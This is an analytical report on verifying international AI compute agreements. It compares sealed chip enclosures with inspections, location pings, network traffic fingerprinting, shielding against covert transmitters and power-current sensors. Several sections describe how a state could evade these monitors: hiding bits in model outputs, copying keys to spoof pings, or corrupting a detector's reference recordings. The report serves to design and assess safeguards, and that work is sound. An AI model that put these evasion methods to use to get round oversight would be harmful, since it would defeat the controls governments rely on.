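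The suspicion had some basis. In September 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* openly proposed building licence-controlled switches into accelerators. Beijing may also have had a commercial motive, since Asia Times reports that some commentators feared the H20 would take sales from Huawei. The dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that China would reject an enclosure designed only in the United States, but it gives little indication of whether China would accept one that its own engineers had helped design.

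In December 2025, news emerged that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company stressed that customers install the software themselves. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, says such a method can place a chip within about 50 miles. It also points to a clause in the bill stating that a kill switch is not required.

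In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A foreign buyer who reads both statements has little reason to rely on a manufacturer's assurances about what is or isn't feasible.

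Trade has meanwhile shrunk for broader reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how US licensing again allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in January 2026. By 18 November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips there despite US approval. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, on how national security was changing its market. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared the way for the annual defence bill to include a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. If each side ends up with its own suppliers, inspectors will need access to factories on both sides.

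### From the data centre to the factory

A stand-alone enclosure requires monitoring at the factory instead of during use. Even a box that nobody could open would be worthless if someone had copied its key or tampered with its processor before it left the factory.

Aarne and Petrie accept that states might one day do without a chip registry if the sealed devices were flawless and nobody was worried about chips outside the system. Even then, chip factories would still need monitoring. Their scheme would require registration and random inspections of these factories and some chipmaking equipment.

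The move has a practical advantage, because there are far fewer advanced chip factories than data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve, and proposes letting chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification scheme. A state that keeps foreign inspectors away from its AI models might also be more willing to admit them to a chip factory, which has no models to steal, though it does have other valuable secrets.

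Monitoring a factory leaves less room for error than monitoring a data centre. An inspector who misses something in a data centre can come back the next month, but a doctored batch that gets past the factory's inspectors may stay in use for years, in boxes designed to prevent anyone from checking it. Repair workshops need the same supervision as factories whenever a technician opens an enclosure, replaces a part and seals it again.

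## What does outside monitoring offer that an enclosure does not, and at what cost?

Outside monitoring gives a Verifier repeated chances to detect cheating, and it lets both sides repair machines and correct their own mistakes along the way. A stand-alone enclosure allows little of this because nearly everything about it has to be right when it is sealed. But monitoring needs access that the Prover can withdraw, and it usually reports violations without stopping them.

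### Six sources of evidence

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a Verifier must determine whether the known data centres did only what their owner declared and whether the owner has other chips hidden elsewhere. An enclosure helps only with the first task, since a sealed accelerator cannot reveal unsealed chips at another site.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months:

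| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of what the chip ran | The Verifier may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Checking them probably takes a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
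| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would expose it 98 per cent of the time. The three layers that depend on people, which Baker and colleagues consider the closest to ready, would alone expose it 88 per cent of the time. In practice the layers are less independent, because a state that limits a secret project to a few loyal people weakens all three of the layers that depend on people at once.

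The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. They also need some tamper resistance of their own. Tamper-proof server enclosures for use with the analogue sensors are among the unsolved problems. The scheme includes FlexHEG as an example of a network tap.

### An inspected data centre

Harack and colleagues describe how several of these layers could work together at one site. Inspectors first confirm that the building, machines and cabling match an agreed plan. Cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers then monitor the hardware for tampering, without measuring what the chips compute. The inspectors return to supervise repairs, make random checks, and carry out any visit the Verifier demands.

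Devices on the network links compute hashes of the traffic, which commit the Prover to a record without revealing it. The Prover keeps the data and later takes it to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guarded together. Software there checks whether the data matches the hashes and whether the work followed the rules, then releases only the result.

The scheme should reveal few secrets. An inspector walking through a data centre sees the layout, equipment and cables, which the inspection is meant to check. Harack and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at much more sensitive sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

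They think developers could produce the monitoring hardware in as little as several months, and that the full system could work within a few years of serious effort. They call enclosures that need no external hardware monitoring more speculative. Their own scheme also has gaps, because it cannot fully check an AI system that uses the internet as it works and because transmitters are becoming small enough to smuggle in. In 2025, they knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

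The number of inspectors also limits what the scheme can cover. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. If an inspector could examine 20 a day for 250 days a year, checking them all once would take about 750 inspector-years. Inspectors therefore have to rely on samples after the first full check.

### What a random sample can find

If a Prover has altered 100 of its 10,000 devices and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This is the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 opened accelerators among 100,000, because for a given sample size the chance depends on the share of devices altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

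If the Prover has altered only one device, the chance falls to 300 in 10,000, or 3 per cent. The last column below assumes that the inspector recognises only one in ten altered devices, which is possible if the Prover is good at restoring seals.

| Altered devices out of 10,000 | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that the inspector recognises one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
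| 1 | 3% | 0.3% |

Repeating the inspection helps only if the alteration lasts, so it is unlikely to catch a spy who needs the device for one afternoon. With a perfect inspector and a fresh sample every month, the chance of finding a single device that stays altered would reach 31 per cent after a year and 50 per cent after 23 months.

More thorough inspections are also more expensive. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a technical post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that inspecting ten racks by taking them apart would mean disassembling or destroying hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. If the Prover has altered 1 per cent of all racks, a sample of ten has only a 10 per cent chance of including an altered one. That chance reaches 95 per cent only if the Prover has altered about 26 per cent of the racks.

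A sensible programme would therefore briefly inspect many machines, X-ray some and take apart very few. The post argues that even rare teardowns deter cheating, because the Prover has to guess what a foreign laboratory might notice. It leaves open whether teardowns would expose the best-hidden alterations.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

Inspections show whether the hardware has changed, but not what it has been computing. Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting device, described earlier, hashes a cluster's traffic so that later audits can check what the cluster computed.

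The hashes alone would not stop a Prover from hiding messages in the traffic, because some packet fields can hold almost any number and the timing of packets can also carry information. The device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers that the AI model gives to its users. When a Verifier reruns a model on the same question, small rounding differences can change the output, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. A Prover could exploit this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

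200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the Prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster answers users at full speed and the Prover controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues expect the leak to shrink as developers learn to make models reproduce their outputs exactly. The Prover could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day.

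A more basic limit is that the design checks what leaves the cluster but does not prevent a forbidden computation inside it. A result that fits into a few bits, such as which of two experiments worked, could still get out. The design also does not limit hidden messages going in.

Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built the traffic-cleaning part to run at that higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They leave it to others to block every other route data could take out of the building.

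### Blocking the other ways out

MIRI tries to close those other routes. Its post cites experiments in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through a 15 cm concrete wall, and ultrasound carried 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel. A Prover could also try power cables, cooling water or hidden optical fibres.

Blocking every bit would be very expensive, so the design tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take about three and a half years. The limit comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry:

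*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the channel's capacity in bits per second, *B* is its bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio. To limit a channel with a bandwidth of 1 GHz to 1,000 bits per second, the Verifier has to keep that ratio below about 1 to 1.4 million.

Several cheap measures could together guard against hidden transmitters. Metal walls weaken the signal, and a jammer raises the noise. Sensors monitor for unauthorized transmissions, and inspectors look for the transmitters themselves. The sensors can still work while the jammer is on, because the Verifier knows exactly what noise the jammer produces and can subtract it.

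The enclosure in this design is a sheet-metal box around eight racks, with doors for technicians. It holds no keys and never destroys anything. If someone cuts a hole in it, an inspector can find the hole by switching on a jammer inside and measuring what leaks out.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks priced at $4 million each. That is 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks, or roughly $60 to $260 per accelerator. Even the upper figure is within the $490 per accelerator left for sealed trays in typical circumstances. But the estimate excludes guards and inspectors, who would probably cost more than the parts.

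The estimate comes from a three-week study of the literature, and nobody has built a prototype. The estimate's largest uncertainty is the price of power filters, which manufacturers now make mostly by hand. The design assumes a guarded building and a Prover who cannot risk being caught even once.

### Measuring the supply current

A sensor on the power supply can look for forbidden work while it is happening. The most recent test is by Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November. It works in three steps:

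1. The operator declares what the GPU will do, for example answer users' questions or sit idle.
2. The Verifier records the current that the GPU draws during this work, as a reference.
3. A program compares later readings with the reference and raises an alarm if they look different.

The program does not need examples of forbidden work. On one Nvidia H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary answers, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

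A false alarm from outside monitoring destroys nothing, but if 100,000 GPUs each raised one every 8.8 hours, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour, which is far too many. The true rate is very uncertain, since the GPU was idle for more than eight of those 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the reference, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the program completely missed the best-disguised training and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the Verifier. Someone therefore has to witness the recording. This has to happen more than once, because the program wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days when it used a short reference made on one day.

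The test also covered only one GPU running a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors. Two studies that Kimpson summarises, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions. Against versions of this disguise, detection fell as low as 48 and 43 per cent respectively, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 per cent with a second test.

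The secrecy problem may be harder to solve. This sensor takes almost 200,000 readings a second, about 200 times the rate that can reveal a GPU's data, so a Prover would probably refuse to hand over the raw readings. A small computer on site could analyse them and release only the alarms, but both sides would have to trust that computer, and it would also need protection from tampering.

### Slowing an attacker until the guards arrive

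An enclosure has to do much less when guards protect the site. A forum comment, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, describes a scenario in which AI chips are kept inside something like a military base. An intruder might still steal some chips and defeat their protection, but the comment assumes that putting them to use would take months. The enclosure therefore only has to slow the intruder down. Technicians can open it for repairs, and its designers don't have to find every flaw in advance.

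A monitored enclosure has to hold for longer than it takes to detect a break-in and respond. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, adopts US government rules that require guards to answer an alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if the secrets are in locked containers. If sensors detect an intruder within one minute and guards arrive five minutes later, an enclosure that takes an hour to open is more than strong enough. A stand-alone enclosure of the same strength would not protect the hardware, because its owner could spend years opening it.

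The standard aims to stop attacks by groups with up to 1,000 experts and $1 billion. It requires interlocking doors and at least two authorised people in the protected area at all times. It also calls for tamper protection on the accelerators, so that even a heavily guarded site does not depend only on its guards.

This argument assumes that the guards want to stop the intruder. The standard protects an AI company from outsiders, and the company's own chief security officer or site manager can approve the site. Under a treaty, the Prover would therefore be certifying its own guards. If the Prover's government orders the break-in, the guards will let the intruder in.

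The forum comment says it then becomes critical that someone notices the breach and that it has serious consequences. It suggests a shared data centre that many parties watch. MIRI similarly suggests guards from several countries, and inspection teams whose members come from different organisations and monitor each other. These arrangements make a secret break-in much harder, but they cannot stop the host country from seizing the site by force, as Harack and colleagues note.

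After a seizure, other governments would have roughly as long to react as the host needs to get something useful from the chips. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about six.

Even an imperfect enclosure could extend this period. If opening each one took a team four hours, 50 teams working around the clock would need 33 days to free 10,000 accelerators. So an enclosure that only slows an attacker can be useful even when the guards are on the attacker's side, provided that other governments learn of the seizure at once and are prepared to act.

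### How the approaches compare

The table compares a stand-alone enclosure with three forms of monitoring. The enclosure cost is the earlier estimate for racks that nobody ever opens.

| | Stand-alone enclosure | Inspected and guarded site | Traffic fingerprints | Current sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect cheating | Milliseconds to seconds | Seconds for sensors, weeks or months for visits | Until the Verifier demands the right data | Seconds in the first test |
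| Response | Automatic | Guards in minutes, governments in days or longer | Governments, after an audit | An investigation |
| What the Verifier learns | Only signed claims, if any | Location, layout and equipment | Hashes and audit results | Possibly secrets, from raw readings |
| Continued access | None | To the site | To the device and the stored data | To the sensors, with visits to renew the reference |
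| Effect of one successful attack | May open every enclosure of that design | Lasts until an inspector finds it | May let out results from the whole cluster | May hide training on every chip that shares the reference |
| Repairs | Very difficult | Under supervision | Little affected | Probably require a new reference |
| Cost | About 7% more accelerators, plus the enclosure | 0.1–0.5% for MIRI's parts, plus staff | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration | No estimate yet |
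| Readiness | Needs research | Inspections ready, MIRI's design unbuilt | Simulated in software | Tested on one GPU |

The enclosure is clearly better on access and speed of response, but monitoring is better on repairs and on recovering from mistakes. If a Verifier discovers that a camera has a blind spot, someone can move the camera the next day, whereas designers who discover a blind spot in a sealed box's mesh may have to replace every box.

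Outside monitoring also limits what an adversary gains from one successful attack. A covert adversary must keep defeating the cameras, taps and inspections, and being caught once may end the whole effort. If the enclosures stand alone, their owner can fail many times in private, and one success gives them a method for defeating the rest.

Monitoring adds proportionally more to the cost of a small site than a large one. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people. At $150,000 per person, twenty posts would cost $15 million a year, which is 0.2 per cent of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Two posts would add 18 per cent to the yearly cost of a one-megawatt site. Enclosures cost roughly the same per accelerator at any site, so they have an advantage if the chips are spread over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers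 will be able to train large models across such sites with little loss of efficiency.

Monitoring can also prevent some violations. In one arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe, the hardware encrypts a finished model with one key from each side. The Prover cannot use the model until the Verifier has checked it and released its own key. A Prover who leaves the agreement loses that model but keeps the chips and can train it again. The arrangement also lets the Verifier withhold its key to a legitimate model as leverage.

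### Connecting a sealed box to the outside

Most designs combine an enclosure with some outside contact. Each addition repairs a weakness of the stand-alone enclosure and brings back a particular dependence:

| Addition | What it achieves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Regular "all OK" signal | Others stop trusting a machine that someone has opened | A working connection, and recipients who act on silence |
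| Liveness ping | Limits how long anyone can work on a machine unnoticed | Two-way contact every few seconds, and a way to investigate silence |
| Expiring licence | Stops a machine whose owner has left the agreement | An outside party willing to issue licences |
| Current sensor | Detects undeclared work inside an intact box | A sensor the Prover cannot alter, and a witnessed reference |
| Occasional inspection | Finds damage that the box did not detect | Access to the site, and a list of where the machines are |

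When an accelerator stops reporting, the Verifier may not be able to tell whether it broke down or was taken away. Cankaya and colleagues infer from Meta's data that a GPU suffers an unexpected hardware failure about once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 would therefore have about 48 failures a day, and that number would often vary by seven in either direction by chance. A Prover could take one extra accelerator to a laboratory every day without noticeably changing the daily total.

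The remedy is to make the Prover account for every machine that loses contact. For data centres in shipping containers, Harack and colleagues suggest automatically requiring reinspection of any container that is out of contact for more than a set number of seconds. Applying this rule to single accelerators would mean about 48 checks a day. A few resident inspectors could manage that, but a stand-alone enclosure is meant to make their constant presence unnecessary.

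Harack and colleagues would guard against copied keys by giving the chips, network switches and sensors separate keys, so that an attacker would have to break several at once without causing a gap in any of the signals.

An arrangement with much less contact would keep the tamper-responsive enclosure and add one visit a year. The inspector would have a random sample of machines sign a fresh number, which would take seconds and would not require opening the box. A machine that had erased its key could not sign. A sample of 300 would again catch most Provers who had triggered the tamper response on 1 per cent of the fleet. The signature check would not detect a Prover who had got past the sensors and left the key in place, so the inspector would still need to examine some enclosures for physical damage.

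## Which agreements would need an enclosure that stands alone?

Few agreements need a stand-alone enclosure. It is worth its cost mainly when whoever holds the chips could shut everyone else out and then do lasting harm before anyone could react. The table applies three tests to five cases.

| Case | Is evidence after the fact enough? | Time to respond | Access after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
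| Domestic regulation | Usually | Enough to stop a long training run | Yes |
| Export to a country that may refuse inspectors | Only for deterring further sales | Little, once the chips have disappeared | Doubtful |
| Treaty between rivals | Until one of them leaves | Days or weeks | No |
| Secret military site | For claims about the past | Depends on the weapon | Probably never existed |
| Model weights at a captured site | No | Minutes | No |

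### Companies under domestic law

A government that regulates its own companies can send police into a data centre, fine the owner or cut off the power. A large training run takes weeks, so a regulator who hears about it halfway through can still stop it.

Signed records would help even if nobody hears about a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie point out that outsiders could check every model on the market against the records of permitted runs, so a company could not sell a forbidden model without exposing itself. They think few companies would spend heavily on a model they could never sell, though one that speeds up a company's own research might still repay its cost. Tamper-evident enclosures and ordinary inspections are enough here, unless the government takes over the company and breaks the rule, in which case the situation resembles a state leaving a treaty.

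### Chips sold abroad

An exporting government has no police in the buyer's country, and a smuggled chip is not at its registered address. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model based on detected smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but these establish only a minimum for the total.

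A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely diversion routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports, and examines the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

Tavenner's article is an interview about *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study assessed whether different kinds of location check are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "pings" met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than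 pings in any of them. The team would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so an answer that returns within one millisecond came from at most 100 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

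CSET puts the accuracy of locating a chip by ping at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A ping also does not show who is using the chip, which a Chinese company could rent remotely.

The larger weakness is that an owner who extracts the key can send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the pings. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small-scale tests.

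A small test of a fingerprinting method is weak evidence that it will work across a whole fleet, because lookalikes become more common as the number of GPUs grows. Suppose the method confuses one pair of GPUs in a million. A test with 100 GPUs contains 4,950 pairs and would almost certainly find no lookalikes, but in a fleet of a million, each GPU would have one on average. A fingerprint also has to stay stable as the chip ages, and nobody should be able to imitate it with another computer.

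### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, a location-check bill introduced in 2025, would let the Commerce Department choose which kinds of check to require. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Both pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the text does not require audits to be random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. The criticism is fair because the sampling calculations for inspections all assume that the owner cannot predict the sample.

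Congress had not yet passed the Act in early December 2026, but its main idea was close to becoming law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China objected in July to a plan to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week.

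On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out accelerators to use its location software, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, and a well-resourced adversary might still fake a chip's location.

None of this requires an enclosure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only means that the law does not require them, so a manufacturer could still add one.

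### What an enclosure would add to export controls

An enclosure would make pings more trustworthy. If opening the box erased the key, a smuggler could not leave a copy of the key behind to answer in the chip's place. A missing answer would give investigators a lead. This use still depends on regular contact, so the enclosure would not stand alone.

It could also keep a smuggled chip from doing what the exporter fears. Aarne and Petrie list several possible rules, and they differ in how much outside help they need:

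| Rule built into the chip | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Run only near a trusted landmark server | Frequent signals from the server |
| Run only with a current licence | A new licence from time to time |
| Run only approved models | A new approval for each new model |
| Refuse large training runs | Nothing, if the limit is fixed |

A sealed box cannot determine its own location, so a location rule always needs an outside signal. A fixed limit on training would work anywhere, even without an internet connection, but someone who bought a smuggled chip could still use it for smaller jobs or to run models that are already trained.

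The exporter can impose such a limit even if the buyer doesn't trust the enclosure, although the dispute over Nvidia's H20 suggests that some buyers would then buy elsewhere. The enclosure would also have to withstand attacks funded by a large and profitable smuggling trade. If developing an attack cost $50 million, as in the earlier example, it would add only about $110 per chip when spread over 450,000 smuggled chips.

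For exports, protecting the key is more urgent, and pings can meet most of the other needs. A stand-alone enclosure is useful where the buyer's government will not admit inspectors and the exporter is mainly worried about large training runs.

### When a state leaves a treaty

Suppose two rival states agree not to use more than 10²⁶ operations for any training run. For years, inspectors, cameras and network taps show that both are complying. Then one state announces that it is leaving the agreement, expels the inspectors and cuts the monitoring cables. The other state knows this immediately, but it can no longer see or influence what its rival's chips are doing.

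The next factor is breakout time, the time between leaving the agreement and finishing the forbidden work. If the other state needs a month to organise sanctions or restart its own programme, a breakout time of two days is too short for it to respond.

Without enclosures, two days is realistic, because 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. If the chips were sealed in trays of four, the state would have to open the trays first. Suppose it already had a method that let a team open one in four hours without losing the chips. Fifty teams working around the clock would then free 50 accelerators an hour. The training run would take about 17 days, even if each accelerator joined it immediately. Five hundred teams would cut that to about five days. The enclosures would delay the run by less time than it takes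 to open them all, because the state can start computing before it has opened every tray.

If a state has no way around the rule, the rule stays in force even after the treaty ends. Aarne and Petrie consider this one of the most important advantages of a rule that the chips enforce themselves. No state can abandon the rule overnight, because none can rewrite it alone. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without enclosures, but the other states would have time to react.

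The amount of time depends on the state's factories. The computing power of installed Nvidia chips has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. If a state's unsealed production kept up that pace, its total computing power would double in ten months (2.3^0.83 ≈ 2), and it would then have as much unsealed computing power as sealed. A state that relied on imports would need far longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone.

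### Why a rule that outlasts the treaty can backfire

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips. If a state breaks a verification agreement and the others find out, they can stop complying the same day. If the chips enforce the agreement, the other states' chips stay locked even after they discover the breach. A state that had secretly learned to open its enclosures could use its chips freely while its rivals worked out how to unlock theirs, and it could veto any update that would unlock them. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this one-sided failure could lead major states to reject the arrangement.

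Their argument rests on a simple model of a race between two blocs. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1 and the value of winning the race be *W*. Let *p* be the first defector's chance of winning if the race avoids catastrophe, and *r* the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, staying in the agreement is the better choice when

1 > (1 − *r*) *p* *W*

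With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 75 per cent, *r* has to be above 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie's own calculation gives a similar figure of about 10 per cent. The result changes considerably with *p*:

| First defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter defection |
|---|---|
| 60% | None |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 26% |

Enclosures that hold on both sides should lower *p*, because a state that leaves the treaty gets little immediate use of its chips, but *p* rises if the enclosures fail on one side. The case for a stand-alone enclosure in a treaty therefore depends on how confident each state is that its rival has no secret method of defeating the enclosure, and a state has no good way to check.

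Aarne and Petrie would favour the enforced rule only if a few hours of forbidden computation could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage, because nobody could then respond in time under a verification agreement. In April 2025 they did not consider this particularly plausible. Faster chips have shortened breakout times since then, but a side that finished a training run would still have much to do before it could win a war.

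Harack and colleagues address the risk that a state leaves the agreement through their choice of where the hardware is placed and who controls it. Both sides would guard the data centre together, so neither would be alone with the machines, though the host country could still seize it. A treaty could reduce what a state gains from a seizure by spreading the hardware across several countries. If the departing state could seize only 20,000 of its 100,000 Rubin accelerators, the run would take more than eight days instead of less than two.

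This protection would not fail everywhere after a single technical discovery, as a sealed box could. But a state would have to keep most of its computing power on foreign soil, where the host could cut it off. States that would accept neither this arrangement nor inspectors have the strongest reason to want a stand-alone enclosure.

### Secret military sites

A military may refuse to let inspectors into a site or say where it is, but it may not have to do either to prove a claim about the past. Aarne and Petrie describe a data centre with no outside connection that releases only a short signed statement of compliance. A laboratory with dangerous biological data could similarly prove that its sealed machines had not trained an AI model on the data, if it could also show that the data had not left the building.

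A stand-alone enclosure is less useful at secret sites than it first appears, because it provides evidence only about the work of the accelerators inside it. Someone still has to confirm that the building contains no unsealed accelerators, and this requires the access that the military refused.

States might also promise that their drones will always keep a human in control, and use a sealed chip to enforce the promise. Aarne and Petrie call this idea quite speculative, partly because the owner could replace the chip with an unrestricted one once war began. An enclosure protects only the chip, so the drone would also have to be designed not to work without the original chip. A promise that can be verified but not enforced might still hold in peacetime if each side could respond in kind to a violation.

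### A model in a captured data centre

If soldiers or thieves take over a data centre that holds a valuable model, finding out afterwards is too late to stop them copying it. Over an unprotected connection of 100 billion bits a second, they could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. The enclosure has to react by itself because the attackers may first cut its connections to the outside.

An automatic response is easiest to justify when the owner wants the protection, because nobody has to impose it. Erasing the keys is enough in this case, and the owner can reload the model from an encrypted backup after a false alarm.

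Tamper detection alone would not stop attackers who used the model without opening the box. The owner could set the box to lock itself unless it received a new approval each day. Attackers who could not obtain an approval could then use the model for at most a day. The box would depend on outside contact in normal times, but it would fail safely if that contact ended.

A harder case is an agreement that gives the rival the model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could preserve the balance of power by placing a copy on a rival's sealed devices. The rival could use the copy privately, and the leading state could not take it back. Requiring daily approval would defeat the purpose, because withholding approval would cut off the rival's access. The enclosure would have to keep the weights secret indefinitely from a state that could study it in its own laboratories. This case depends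 on a stand-alone enclosure more completely than any of the others.

### Chips outside the enclosures

Under any agreement, an enclosure restricts only the chips inside it. A party could break the rule without opening an enclosure by using chips that already exist, were made secretly or were never declared. If the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100 and ran in one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 31 hours at peak speed.

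Such chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Most of the others probably belong to ordinary companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 44 Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts each, or some 3,200 accelerators. At peak speed, these would perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. A state that hid that many accelerators could break the cap without defeating any enclosures.

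Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' records, then register the older chips, inspect them at random and add enclosures to as many as possible. Intelligence agencies would look for chips the census missed, as they have looked for undeclared nuclear sites. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover most chips because a few large companies own them, though governments could press those companies to falsify their records. A registry of unsealed chips would bring back much of the outside monitoring that a stand-alone enclosure was meant to replace.

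Such agreements would probably exempt gaming graphics cards, since a buyer who collected enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention. That exemption is reasonable as long as dangerous models need enormous clusters. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, smaller hidden sites will be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the controls on known chips do.
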